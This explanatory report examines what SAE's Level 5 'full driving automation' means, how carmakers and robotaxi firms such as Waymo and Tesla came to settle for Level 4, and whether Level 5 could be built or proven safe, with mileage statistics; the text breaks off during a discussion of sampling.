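# Level 5 driving and the idea of a fully autonomous AI agent

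## What Level 5 means in the SAE driving standard

Level 5, or full driving automation, describes a system that could drive a car wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could. It is the highest of six levels in J3016, the standard that defines the vocabulary of automated driving, published by SAE International, a worldwide association of engineers. Developers have built driverless services at Level 4, but since 2018 some of them, including John Krafcik of the robotaxi company Waymo, have doubted that anyone will ever reach Level 5. Meanwhile, people who classify AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings) have borrowed the idea of levels, and their scales often end in "full autonomy". Could an agent reach that level, or does the phrase have no definite meaning? Driving is a good place to start because the committee that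 wrote its standard had to define "full".

The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The 2018 edition was in force when the doubts about Level 5 began, and it differs from the current one in a few words that matter. A successor is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project under the same title that began in August 2023. SAE took most of its scheme from levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013, and added the level for full automation.

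At Level 0 a person does all the driving, even if the car can brake by itself for a moment in an emergency. At Level 1 a system handles either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person has to be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, within stated limits. A Level 5 system does the same without those limits. Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control for the motorway and a Level 4 parking feature.

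### The working terms

SAE built these levels from four ideas, and most confusion about Level 5 comes from losing track of one of them.

The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. On a trip to the supermarket, it includes holding the lane, braking for a van that pulls out, watching a cyclist, and deciding to pass a bus and signalling first. It excludes choices such as whether and when to go, which SAE calls strategic and leaves to the user at every level, including Level 5. The operator of a taxi fleet may let software pick routes and even destinations, but the operator still sets the purposes the software works towards.

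The *operational design domain* (ODD) of a driving feature is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as road type, area, weather, time of day and speed. A traffic-jam assistant's ODD might be slow freeway traffic, so the assistant would be outside its ODD once the jam clears. Some ODDs are very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to drive only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

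*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its ODD. If an adaptive cruise control sensor fails, the driver provides the fallback by taking over the pedals.

A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state to which a person or a system brings the car when the trip cannot or should not go on. The usual picture is a car on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. Depending on what has failed and where, a stop in the lane may have to do. (The words "stable" and "stopped" are new in 2021. The 2018 edition had only "a condition".)

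### Same passenger, different roads

With these terms in hand, the upper half of the scale fits into a small table.

| Level | Who does the dynamic driving task | Who does the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The system | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5 | The system | The system | Unlimited |

The big change for the human comes between Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 user has to stay alert enough to take the wheel within seconds, while a Level 4 user is a passenger and may fall asleep. If a Level 4 feature works only on freeways and the freeway ends, the car can alert a sleeping passenger to resume driving. If the passenger does not wake up, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. Nobody's safety depends on the passenger waking up, but the car may stop before it reaches the destination.

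The human's role is the same at Level 4 and Level 5. In SAE International's table of user roles, a person inside the car is a passenger at both levels, and a person outside it is either a dispatcher, who sends the car on its way, or a remote assistant. The few entries that differ concern the limits of the ODD, and a Level 5 feature has no such limits. Level 5 therefore expands the roads, weather and hours in which the car can drive itself, without making it more independent of the person on board.

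By the wording of the SAE standard, a Level 5 car could request human help, although Level 5 is often glossed as "no human needed." The standard's table lists a remote assistant under Level 5 as well as Level 4. Remote assistance, a term new in the 2021 edition, means information or advice from a person elsewhere when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane, and a person looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car keeps its level because the system still does all the steering and braking. The committee did not specify how often a Level 5 car could request help before the claim that it can manage every ordinary road became doubtful.

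### The definition, clause by clause

SAE defines Level 5 as the "sustained and unconditional (i.e., not ODD-specific) performance" by an automated driving system of the whole dynamic driving task and the fallback. "Sustained" means that the system keeps driving both during and between events on the road, so momentary emergency braking does not count as driving automation.

Level 5 owes its reputation to the word "unconditional", which the standard uses in a narrower sense than the everyday one: a Level 5 system does not have to drive through floods, for example. The definition specifies in brackets that the feature has no operational design domain (ODD), and a note explains what this requires. In SAE International's 2018 edition, the system must handle "all driver-manageable road conditions within its region of the world". The 2021 edition drops "driver-manageable" from the note and instead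 requires the system to handle all road conditions in which a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably operate an ordinary car.

The 2018 edition already mentioned the typically skilled driver in section 8.7, where the committee explains how Level 5 differs from Level 4. Moving that driver into the note made it explicit that "full" in "full driving automation" is relative to a human being. This report calls that driver the reference human, whose ability determines what "all conditions" covers. The word "typically" rules out using an exceptional driver, such as a rally champion, as the standard, and "reasonably" seems to exclude roads that an average driver might survive with luck but should not have tried.

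SAE does not define the "region of the world" within which a Level 5 vehicle must be able to drive. The examples suggest an area the size of a country, since one describes a Level 5 vehicle that can drive on all mapped roads in the United States that a human could navigate. A person can also drive on unmapped roads, so a car limited to mapped ones still appears to have a geographical limit, though a small one. Level 5 covers only roads in SAE's sense, meaning those open to the public, including car parks and accessible private campuses, but not off-road land such as a farmer's field.

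Within the region, a Level 5 car may have no "design-based" restrictions on weather, time of day or place. Its makers may not design it only for dry roads, daylight or the suburbs. Because the rule covers only restrictions in the design, a car that fails to finish a trip can still be Level 5.

The committee then makes two concessions. First, a Level 5 car does not have to keep driving in conditions that defeat human drivers too, such as white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice. When it meets one of these, it performs the fallback, for instance by pulling over, and waits until conditions improve. Second, under section 8.8, a car that can drive on every road in the United States can still be Level 5 if its operator keeps it out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. SAE reasons that this limit does not come from any lack of technical ability.

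Section 8.8 also repeats the requirement that a Level 5 system be able to drive anywhere that a typically skilled person reasonably can. SAE International concedes there that, taken literally, this requirement "might otherwise be impossible to achieve". The concession appears in the 2018 edition and, with no change of substance, in the 2021 one. The committee wrote only that a literal reading might make Level 5 impossible, and the section exists to soften that reading. It opens by mentioning "technical and practical considerations", but its only example, which concerns law and business, excuses a car from crossing a border. The section doesn't excuse a car that cannot manage a steep, unlit lane in sleet when local people drive it every week, so most of the literal requirement still stands.

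Popular versions of the definition lose these qualifications. SAE's own public chart, as printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), describes Level 5 as a feature that can drive "under all conditions", without mentioning a typical driver or a region. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online plain-language guide to J3016, uses the phrase "you can reach any destination". That is a fair summary of the contrast with Level 4, where some destinations stay out of reach, but it overstates the definition, because a Level 5 vehicle may still have to wait out a flood. Even the example that SAE prints directly under the definition describes complete trips regardless of road, traffic and weather. Someone who has read only these versions will conclude that Level 5 is a fantasy, which is probably true of Level 5 as they describe it.

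### Four cases

The definition is easier to judge when it has to sort particular cars.

A robotaxi that can drive anywhere in one city, at any hour, with nobody at the wheel, is still Level 4 because it is limited to that city. SAE says it is incorrect to call such a vehicle "fully automated" because the distinction matters to people who cannot drive. Only a Level 5 car could do everything for them that an ordinary car does for a driver, including trips outside the city.

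That verdict is firm if the city limits reflect what the technology can do. It is less certain if the system could drive anywhere in the country and the company stays in the city because its paying customers are there. By the reasoning of section 8.8, a limit set for business reasons rather than by ability does not disqualify a car from Level 5. But under a footnote the committee added to section 6 in 2021, a manufacturer may also set an ODD for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management. A car with a limited ODD is by definition not Level 5, so the two passages support opposite conclusions. The better reading is perhaps that section 8.8 covers only the outer border of a region, and that a city is too small to be one. The text does not settle this because it does not define "region".

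A car that stops in a blizzard no driver could handle is clearly still Level 5, because the standard's note prescribes stopping in those conditions.

Suppose a car stops in snow that local people drive through. If its makers designed it to stop there, it has a weather restriction and is Level 4, however well it drives for the rest of the year. But it is unclear whose skill the car should be measured against. A typically skilled driver in a northern town routinely copes with packed snow, while one from a warm coast leaves the car at home, and both may live in the same "region of the world". The car might still qualify as Level 5 if the standard means a typical driver from the whole region, but not if it means a typical driver on that road. Section 8.7 states SAE's purpose of giving people who cannot drive the mobility of those who can. That supports using the local driver, because a non-driver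 in the northern town has neighbours who get to work in the snow, though this is an inference. Comparing the car with a human driver therefore settles the clear cases of "all conditions" but leaves borderline ones open.

Last, under section 8.2 of the SAE standard, a feature that its manufacturer designed to be Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road on which it cannot operate. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intent rather than a test result, which affects whether anyone could ever show that a car is Level 5.

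The car in the local snow and the car on the impossible road have both stopped where a person would have driven on. One is Level 4 and the other Level 5 because their engineers were trying to build different things. SAE doesn't say how many failures a claim of design intent can survive, but the word "automatically" suggests that there is a limit, and that a manufacturer whose cars stopped on every third hill could not go on calling them Level 5 in good faith. Until that limit is reached, the label works as a kind of promise. *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a developer who states a level and an ODD is promising the public that the feature can do certain things, though even a clear promise may be one that nobody should make.

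### Two scales in one ladder

The SAE scale is about who drives, but its last step, to Level 5, is about where the system can drive. The committee explains why in section 6. It calls a system's role in relation to its user "orthogonal" to the conditions in which the system plays that role. Adaptive cruise control, for example, has the same role whether it works at low speeds, high speeds or all speeds. The division of labour between human and machine and the ODD are therefore two independent axes, which SAE collapsed into a single set of levels "for simplicity".

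This simplicity has drawbacks. Levels 1 to 4 specify a role but not the conditions in which a feature works, so an accurate description must also give the ODD. SAE calls the combination of level and ODD a usage specification, such as Level 4 at low speed in a given city centre. Only Levels 0 and 5 need no ODD, Level 0 because there is no feature to limit and Level 5 because it covers everywhere by definition. Some combinations also have no number of their own. A system that steered and braked on every road in the country under a driver's constant supervision would be classed simply as Level 2, despite having the reach of Level 5.

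A higher level is also not necessarily harder to achieve. Driverless shuttles have run on enclosed tracks at airports for decades, and they are Level 4 because nobody aboard has any part in the driving. SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A developer could therefore reach Level 4 quickly by choosing an easy ODD, then spend many years enlarging it while staying at Level 4.

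Section 8.3 of the standard describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name kinds of feature and do not rank them by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. Level 4 is therefore not "better" than Level 3. A feature also cannot be at a fractional level, such as 4.7. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of an industry climbing from Level 4 to Level 5 or getting stuck on the way.

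Section 8.3 is right that the order of the levels indicates little about quality or about which feature a company should build first, but it was probably never going to stop people from reading the levels as steps and asking when somebody will reach Level 5. The committee numbered the levels from 0 to 5, named the ends "no" and "full" automation, and wrote at the close of the document that its distinctions allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". Section 8.7 also calls Level 5 the inverse of Level 0, as if they were opposite ends of a scale. The order is real in one respect: as the numbers rise, the system takes over more of what the driver used to do, until at Level 4 nothing is left for the driver.

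J3016 never classifies a car as "autonomous", although the driving industry and its observers use that word most. Section 7.1.1 gives the reasons. Researchers in robotics and AI long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. The word then spread until it meant little more than "automated", which obscured the question of whether a vehicle depends on others for something important, such as data. SAE thinks a vehicle that does should be called "cooperative". Usage is also inconsistent. Some people reserve "autonomous" for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states have written it into law for roughly Level 3 and above.

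The committee's remaining objection is that autonomy, in law, means the capacity for self-governance, which no automated car has. Even the most advanced system follows its algorithms and obeys its users, who choose the destination, though a Level 5 car may delay handing over control until it is safe to do so. A Level 5 car could therefore be fully automated, with no restrictions on which roads it uses and no driver on board, and still lack autonomy in the legal sense. It could also lack autonomy in the roboticist's sense if it relied on outside data to find its way.

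## How the driving industry came to settle for Level 4

In the 2010s, forecasts of fully automated cars gave specific dates. In 2015, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, predicted "complete autonomy" within two years. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2018 he promised a cross-country trip within three to six months. In 2019 he told investors to expect more than a million robotaxis by 2020. Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US* (2026) lists these promises and several more, none of which came true on time.

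Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also made optimistic promises. In 2018 it planned to have 20,000 driverless Jaguars by 2022, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo CEO*, but eight years later its whole fleet is about a fifth of that size. That promise was about the number of cars, whereas Musk promised a car that could go anywhere. Waymo was already "shooting for Level 4" by January 2017, according to Fortune (2017).

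Few people outside the industry could have learned this from Waymo's wording. In the same month, John Krafcik, then its chief executive, talked of "fully self-driving cars". Waymo still calls its rides "fully autonomous", although SAE International objects to such wording for robotaxis confined to a city. The company's plans had implied for nearly two years what Krafcik told the public that month, so Waymo did not give up on Level 5 in 2018.

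### Krafcik in November 2018

At a Wall Street Journal conference on 13 November 2018, Krafcik said he expected driverless cars to take decades to become widespread. He doubted that the industry would ever build one that could drive at any time of year, in any weather and any condition. "Autonomy always will have some constraints," he said (CNET, reprinted in Climateer Invest, 2019). BNN Bloomberg's *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018), on the same talk, adds that he could not envisage the technology working without some kind of "user interaction".

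His reasons came from experience. Waymo had taken seven years to put its first driverless cars on the road, a couple more to improve the design and send out a small fleet, and another year to get 100 cars driving in fully autonomous mode. It was also about to launch a paid service, which gave him a reason to sound confident and makes his admission more believable. But the service would cover only a small part of Arizona, so Waymo also stood to benefit if people didn't expect rides everywhere.

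Later that month he went further, telling a CNN reporter that Level 5 was "a somewhat unreasonable expectation" and "sort of not even necessary", because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. The article also uses the word "impossible", but that is the reporter's paraphrase.

Both times, Krafcik described a car that could make any journey in any weather. The SAE standard, including the edition in force in 2018, requires only what a human driver could manage within one region. Santiago is therefore an odd example, especially because the road stops at the Darién Gap, a stretch of jungle between Panama and Colombia, so no human could drive the whole way. At the conference, Krafcik said that driving in all conditions can be difficult for humans too. He took this as a reason to doubt Level 5, but SAE's definition already allowed for it.

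Taken literally, Krafcik's remarks are compatible with Level 5, because even a Level 5 car has constraints and the current standard allows it to request remote advice. But he probably meant something stronger. He told CNN that Waymo's cars would keep to designated areas on familiar roads, that these areas would expand over time, and that he did not foresee the need for human drivers ever disappearing entirely. This forecast conflicts with Level 5 because it is about ordinary roads.

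He explained the commercial thinking behind it at a dinner in January 2020, which Leaf and Dunn (2020) described the next morning in *The Driverless Car Moonshot Is Over*. He said Waymo's moonshot had ended in 2015, when a car with no driver controls carried a passenger through Austin. Missions like Apollo ran a high risk of "some catastrophic failure", but a company that hopes to deliver millions of rides a day has to do the same thing over and over with very high confidence. Level 4 suits that aim because a company can choose roads it knows and drive them until the results are dependable. At the time, about 1,500 people a month were using the service, all in parts of Phoenix.

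### Volkswagen and the cost of driving everywhere

Volkswagen's doubts about Level 5 began with its cost. In *Volkswagen says driverless vehicles have limited appeal and high cost*, Taylor (2019) interviewed Thomas Sedran, the company's head of commercial vehicles, at the Geneva motor show for Reuters. Sedran compared the complexity of a completely driverless car to that of a manned mission to Mars. "Level 5 will never happen globally," he said, because it would need the latest mobile networks everywhere, constantly updated, detailed digital maps, and near-perfect road markings. Only a very few cities would have all of these, and even there a large puddle in heavy rain could force a driver to step in.

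Cost was another obstacle. Sensors, processors and software for a Level 3 car already cost about €50,000, and Sedran wanted the sensors to come down to €6,000 or €7,000. Maps and cloud computing would add hundreds of millions of euros a year for a fleet. He asked who would keep spending that much for five years without a clear business case.

People can drive without most of the things on Sedran's list. A typically skilled driver copes with worn lane markings and no phone signal. Sedran assumed that cars would always need this help, and his "never" applies to cars that do. His prices are also out of date. The IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly outlook on electric cars, puts a current Waymo vehicle at around $70,000, down from more than $100,000 for the Jaguars. Baidu, a Chinese competitor, says it can build an entire robotaxi for under $30,000,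 which is less than Sedran's figure for the Level 3 equipment alone. His objection about puddles has held up better.

His colleague Alex Hitzinger, who ran Volkswagen Autonomy, was blunter about the engineering. VW had created the subsidiary in October 2019 to develop systems from Level 4 upwards. At the CES trade show in January 2020, he too compared Level 5 to going to Mars, and said "Maybe it will never happen," as WardsAuto's *VW Exec* (2020) reported. Level 4 might be the highest level the industry reaches. To make the technology viable, he said, "you have to reduce the complexity of the problem", and limiting a car to motorways or parking does that. He was planning a Level 4 minivan for around 2025.

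Even Level 4 was too big a problem for some investors. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company they owned together.

### Three experts in 2023

Six months after Argo closed, Ziegler (2023) asked three experts about Level 5 for the Wall Street Journal article *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving?* Unlike Krafcik, he used a skilled driver as the standard, so the experts' answers apply more directly to SAE's definition of Level 5.

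Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Level 5 driving might never be possible, or was at least many years or decades away. Juergen Reers of the consulting firm Accenture thought it would take human-level artificial intelligence, and pointed out that there was no accepted theory of how to build that. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, was not sure that full automation everywhere was the goal, and said "the market will tell."

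Rajkumar and Reers were both pessimistic, but for different reasons. Reers worried about edge cases, the rare events that no one can cover in advance. He argued that an AI system needs millions of examples where a person needs a few, and that it cannot reason through an unfamiliar scene. Rajkumar called the focus on AI a red herring. He wanted several kinds of sensor on each car, so that if the camera's software fails to recognise a kangaroo, the radar or the lidar (a laser-based sensor that measures distance) still detects an obstacle and the car stops.

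If Reers was right about what is missing, better AI should bring Level 5 closer, and few people would now say as flatly as he did that AI cannot reason. Better AI would help less if Rajkumar was right, because Level 5 would then depend on how well sensors detect things in sleet or glare. Rajkumar noted that companies had put their early robotaxis in places with very little rain or snow.

### Musk's case

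Elon Musk did not give up on Level 5 as others in the industry did. In 2020 he said he was confident that Tesla would complete "the basic functionality for level 5 autonomy" that year. The phrase is loose, since a car that attempts every manoeuvre but gets some wrong arguably has the basic functionality. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and the first cars without monitors followed in early 2026.

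Elon Musk made his largest claim yet at Tesla's shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026. According to *Musk* (2026), a dpa news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, he said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, although its availability would depend on regulators. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for an investor site, reports that he is 99% confident that unsupervised driving will work "everywhere on Earth next year".

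This goes beyond Level 5 on geography, but Musk doesn't mention weather in either report. If the software could also handle any weather a skilled driver could, it would qualify as Level 5 despite his caveat about regulators.

There is a serious argument behind the forecast. Tesla sells ordinary owners a supervised version of its software, which is Level 2 in SAE's terms but can be used on an unusually wide range of roads. Condon (2026) explains in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* that Musk hopes one day to send an unsupervised version to hundreds of thousands of existing cars as a software update. If that worked, Tesla could remove most of the geographical limits at once instead of opening one city after another.

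So far, though, Tesla has reimposed limits whenever it has removed the human supervisor. Its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, runs only inside a geofence, a boundary that the company draws on a map. At the December meeting, Musk urged caution about expansion, and he thought it dangerous to give the public the tools to recover a stuck car remotely. In April he had blamed the slow rollout to private owners on complex intersections, bad road markings and weather, two of which were on Sedran's list in 2019.

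Tesla has still grown faster this year than its critics expected. In May, Electrek counted about 30 unsupervised Teslas in three Texas cities and saw no sign that the company could expand as fast as Musk was promising. By early September there were more than 200, roughly a sevenfold increase in four months, though well short of the "widespread in the US" that Musk had forecast for the end of the year.

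### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a public service | 14 (September) | 8 (December) |
| Cars running with no safety driver | More than 4,000 (September) | More than 200 (September) |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million (to June) | 10 million (to December) |

Waymo's city count comes from its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and its mileage comes from its published safety figures. Condon gives the size of both fleets. Sina's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the December meeting, gives Tesla's city count and mileage, and places all eight cities in Texas and Florida.

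Waymo's cars drive well within their limits. Waymo reports that they have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways, and it is not evidence of how the cars would perform on roads they have never been allowed to use.

Those limits include area and weather. In Las Vegas, riders can travel only within a 24-square-mile area. Waymo's cars handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, according to the company's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), but in October 2025 it was still testing them for snow and planned to set rules for when they would operate in each place. The cars had hardly any snow to practice in before the public service opened in Denver because, as Westword reported, the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century.

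Flooding and a power cut have both disrupted Waymo's robotaxis. *Is Elon Musk's driverless future timeline realistic?* (Davies, 2026) reports that the cars got stuck at dead traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut in 2025, and that by May 2026 Waymo had recalled some 3,800 robotaxis because they could enter flooded roads at high speed. On 18 November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it paused service across the Bay Area before the bad weather arrived, citing forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides (Lund, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

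Refusing to enter a flooded road does not count against Level 5, since a Level 5 car may do the same. But suspending rides across a metropolitan area because of a forecast looks like the kind of weather limit that keeps a service at Level 4, since some streets presumably stayed dry enough for local people to drive on. Part of the reason for suspending rides may also be ordinary caution about passengers and publicity.

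Freeways are a less clear case. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), from the small local site Focal News, reports that state regulators barred Waymo from California's freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents. A legal ban does not always reflect what a car can do, but a ban that follows safety incidents probably does in part.

The International Energy Agency writes that Level 5 cars are "not currently in sight". It says this in passing, in a chapter about electric vehicles, and gives no argument for it, so the remark is better read as a summary of expert opinion than as separate evidence. More usefully, the agency reports that Level 4 taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, and that the global fleet more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles.

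Carmakers are backing away from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz, the first to sell such a system, dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026, and BMW reportedly plans to do the same. The agency notes that Level 4 avoids the mid-drive handover and the legal uncertainty it brings. Private cars have thus moved towards improved driver-supervised systems and taxi fleets towards Level 4, with little in between.

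### Does the widening favour Krafcik or Musk?

The limits have widened enormously since Krafcik spoke. In 2018 Waymo's trial in Phoenix had about 400 riders, according to Inverse, and the company expected its first commercial service to cover 100 square miles. On 27 October 2026 Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles in five cities over the following week. It had covered its first million miles without a driver by February 2023, as Waymo (2023) recorded, and has since driven about 270 times as far. (It also misses targets. Waymo (2025) was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and dpa's figure in December was a little over half a million.)

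The growth in these numbers is consistent both with eventually reaching Level 5 and with what Krafcik told CNN, that the areas would widen but some limit would always remain. It therefore makes more sense to look at how each extension happens and which limits have been slowest to move.

Waymo prepares each new city separately. It tests its cars on local streets for months and then, as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes, gives driverless rides to employees before it admits the public. In Denver, about a year passed between the cars' arrival and the first public riders. Waymo has begun preparing in Toronto and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028. It can prepare many cities at once, and it says that what one car learns benefits the whole fleet, so later cities may well take less time. But if each city takes about a year, a company would reach the big cities fairly soon and the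 small towns very late, if it ever saw a reason to serve them.

Self-driving cars have been slower to overcome limits on weather than limits on location, and weather was what Krafcik stressed at the conference. In 2023, Bayen compared driving with aviation. Engineers built aircraft that could fly through worse and worse turbulence, yet every aircraft still has a "safe set" of conditions that its pilots must stay within. If driving follows the same path, the safe set will keep growing but will always have limits. The comparison doesn't settle whether those limits will one day lie beyond anything a skilled driver would attempt. If they do, that would be enough for Level 5 by SAE's definition, and Krafcik's sentence about constraints would still be true.

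On balance, the record so far fits Krafcik's view better, mainly because of Tesla. Musk believes more firmly than any other company's chief in cars that can drive everywhere, yet Tesla runs its driverless cars inside boundaries, as its competitors do. His missed deadlines are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show that he is bad at predicting dates, and some of what he promised did arrive, late and in a smaller form. Krafcik's prediction is also easier to defend, because he said "always" and so has no deadline to miss. Musk, whose current deadline is the end of 2027, would have a stronger case if a driverless service opened in an unfamiliar town without months of preparation, or kept running through a snowstorm in which local people were still driving to work.

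Krafcik's other claim, that Level 5 is not necessary, depends on who needs the car. It is true for a taxi company, which makes its money in densely populated areas. The International Energy Agency reports estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis by 2035, probably concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. People who cannot drive and live outside those cities would still need someone else to drive them.

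## What "never" can mean: impossible, unprovable or not worth building

People who say that Level 5 will never happen don't all mean the same thing. Thomas Sedran of Volkswagen was talking mostly about its cost. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon doubted that the technology could do it. A safety engineer might mean that a company could build such a car but have no way to show that it works everywhere. A more radical view is that "drive everywhere" is too vague to be a goal.

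These claims need different evidence, and an argument for one often doesn't support another. If automating driving on the last roads would lose money, that doesn't show that a machine can't drive on them. People make the same four claims about AI agents and also confuse them.

| What "never" might mean | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea makes no sense | A contradiction in the definition | A consistent account of what the car has to do |
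| No machine could do it | Some part of driving that needs an ability machines cannot have | A physical system that already does the task |
| Nobody could show that a machine does it | A need for more testing than any fleet could carry out | A feasible test whose results carry over to untested roads |
| The last conditions are not worth the cost | Costs per trip above what anyone would pay | A buyer for the last roads, or a cheap way to reach them |

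### Is it incoherent, or beyond any machine?

SAE's definition of Level 5 is coherent. The car has to manage the conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, and people drive in those conditions every day. Nobody can say exactly where a "region of the world" ends or whose skill in snow counts, but a term can have clear cases without an exact threshold, as "tall" does.

In September 2026, SAE International published a revision of J3016 that replaces the 2021 edition. Its summary describes Level 5 as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive", and notes that these short descriptions are not the definitions. Taken alone, the phrase might include conditions that only a rally champion could handle, which the word "typically" excluded, but it still limits Level 5 to conditions in which humans can drive.

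Human drivers are also evidence against the claim that no machine could drive at Level 5. A driver is a physical system with two eyes, a sense of balance and a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so the task is physically possible. This doesn't show that engineers will manage it, or when. Birds showed that heavy things can fly, but it still took people thousands of years to build a working aircraft.

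Anyone who thinks that machines will always fall short therefore has to name the part of driving they can't do. One candidate is reading other people's intentions. Rajkumar told Ziegler in 2023 that techniques for detecting human intent were not foolproof, so cars would have to stay cautious for the foreseeable future. Alexandre Bayen of Berkeley thought it was still an open question how a fully automated car should interact with a human it has no information about. Both are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show that machines can never match the typical driver, who also misreads pedestrians. "Manageable by a human" doesn't mean free of crashes, since Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

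No human driver proves that Level 5 is possible, because no single driver does everything it requires. A typical driver in Phoenix has never driven on packed snow, and a typical driver in northern Minnesota may never have driven through a dust storm. Millions of people each drive well in a small part of the country, but a Level 5 car would have to match all of them.

I think the reply shows that Level 5 is harder than "as good as a person" suggests, but not that it is impossible. People who move from Texas to Minnesota learn to drive in snow, often within a winter or two, and they don't forget how to drive in Texas. One brain can hold both skills, and there is no obvious reason why learning a hundredth local skill should erase the first. Local drivers also owe some of their advantage to winter tyres, which a company can buy, and to knowing when to stay at home, which SAE leaves to the user.

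### How many miles would prove it?

Suppose a company has built the car and wants to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The obvious method is to drive it a long way and count the deaths.

Say the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is *p*, and that miles are independent of each other. The chance of getting through *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the car has in fact had no failures, how large could *p* still be? The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

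(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials with no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials with no failure are enough to support a limit of about 3 in 1,000 at that confidence level, but not a lower one.

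*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, does this calculation for cars. To lower the bound to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* has to be 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

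That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also estimated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the 100 cars five centuries. The required distance falls quickly as the advantage grows. By their formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles.

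Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", at least not before putting the cars on sale. Their forecast about mileage now looks dated. Waymo had 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, and in late October the head of its parent company said the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo reached that total by carrying passengers in a few places and then in more, which is close to the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended.

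Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes less time to collect enough data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or worse, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is too wide to be luck, so the claim that nobody could ever show driverless cars to be safer was too pessimistic for the streets where Waymo operates.

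Tesla's record is too short to show much. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether its 10 million miles include supervised driving. Even if all of them were driverless and nobody died, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit about 27 times the human rate.

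### Why miles in one place prove little about another

Waymo's mileage doesn't show that it has passed RAND's test. The figure of 275 million miles was for cars that can drive in all the conditions a human can, which is why Kalra and Paddock compared them with the death rate on all American roads. The miles would have to be a fair sample of American driving, including unlit back roads in January. Waymo's come from five metropolitan areas, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

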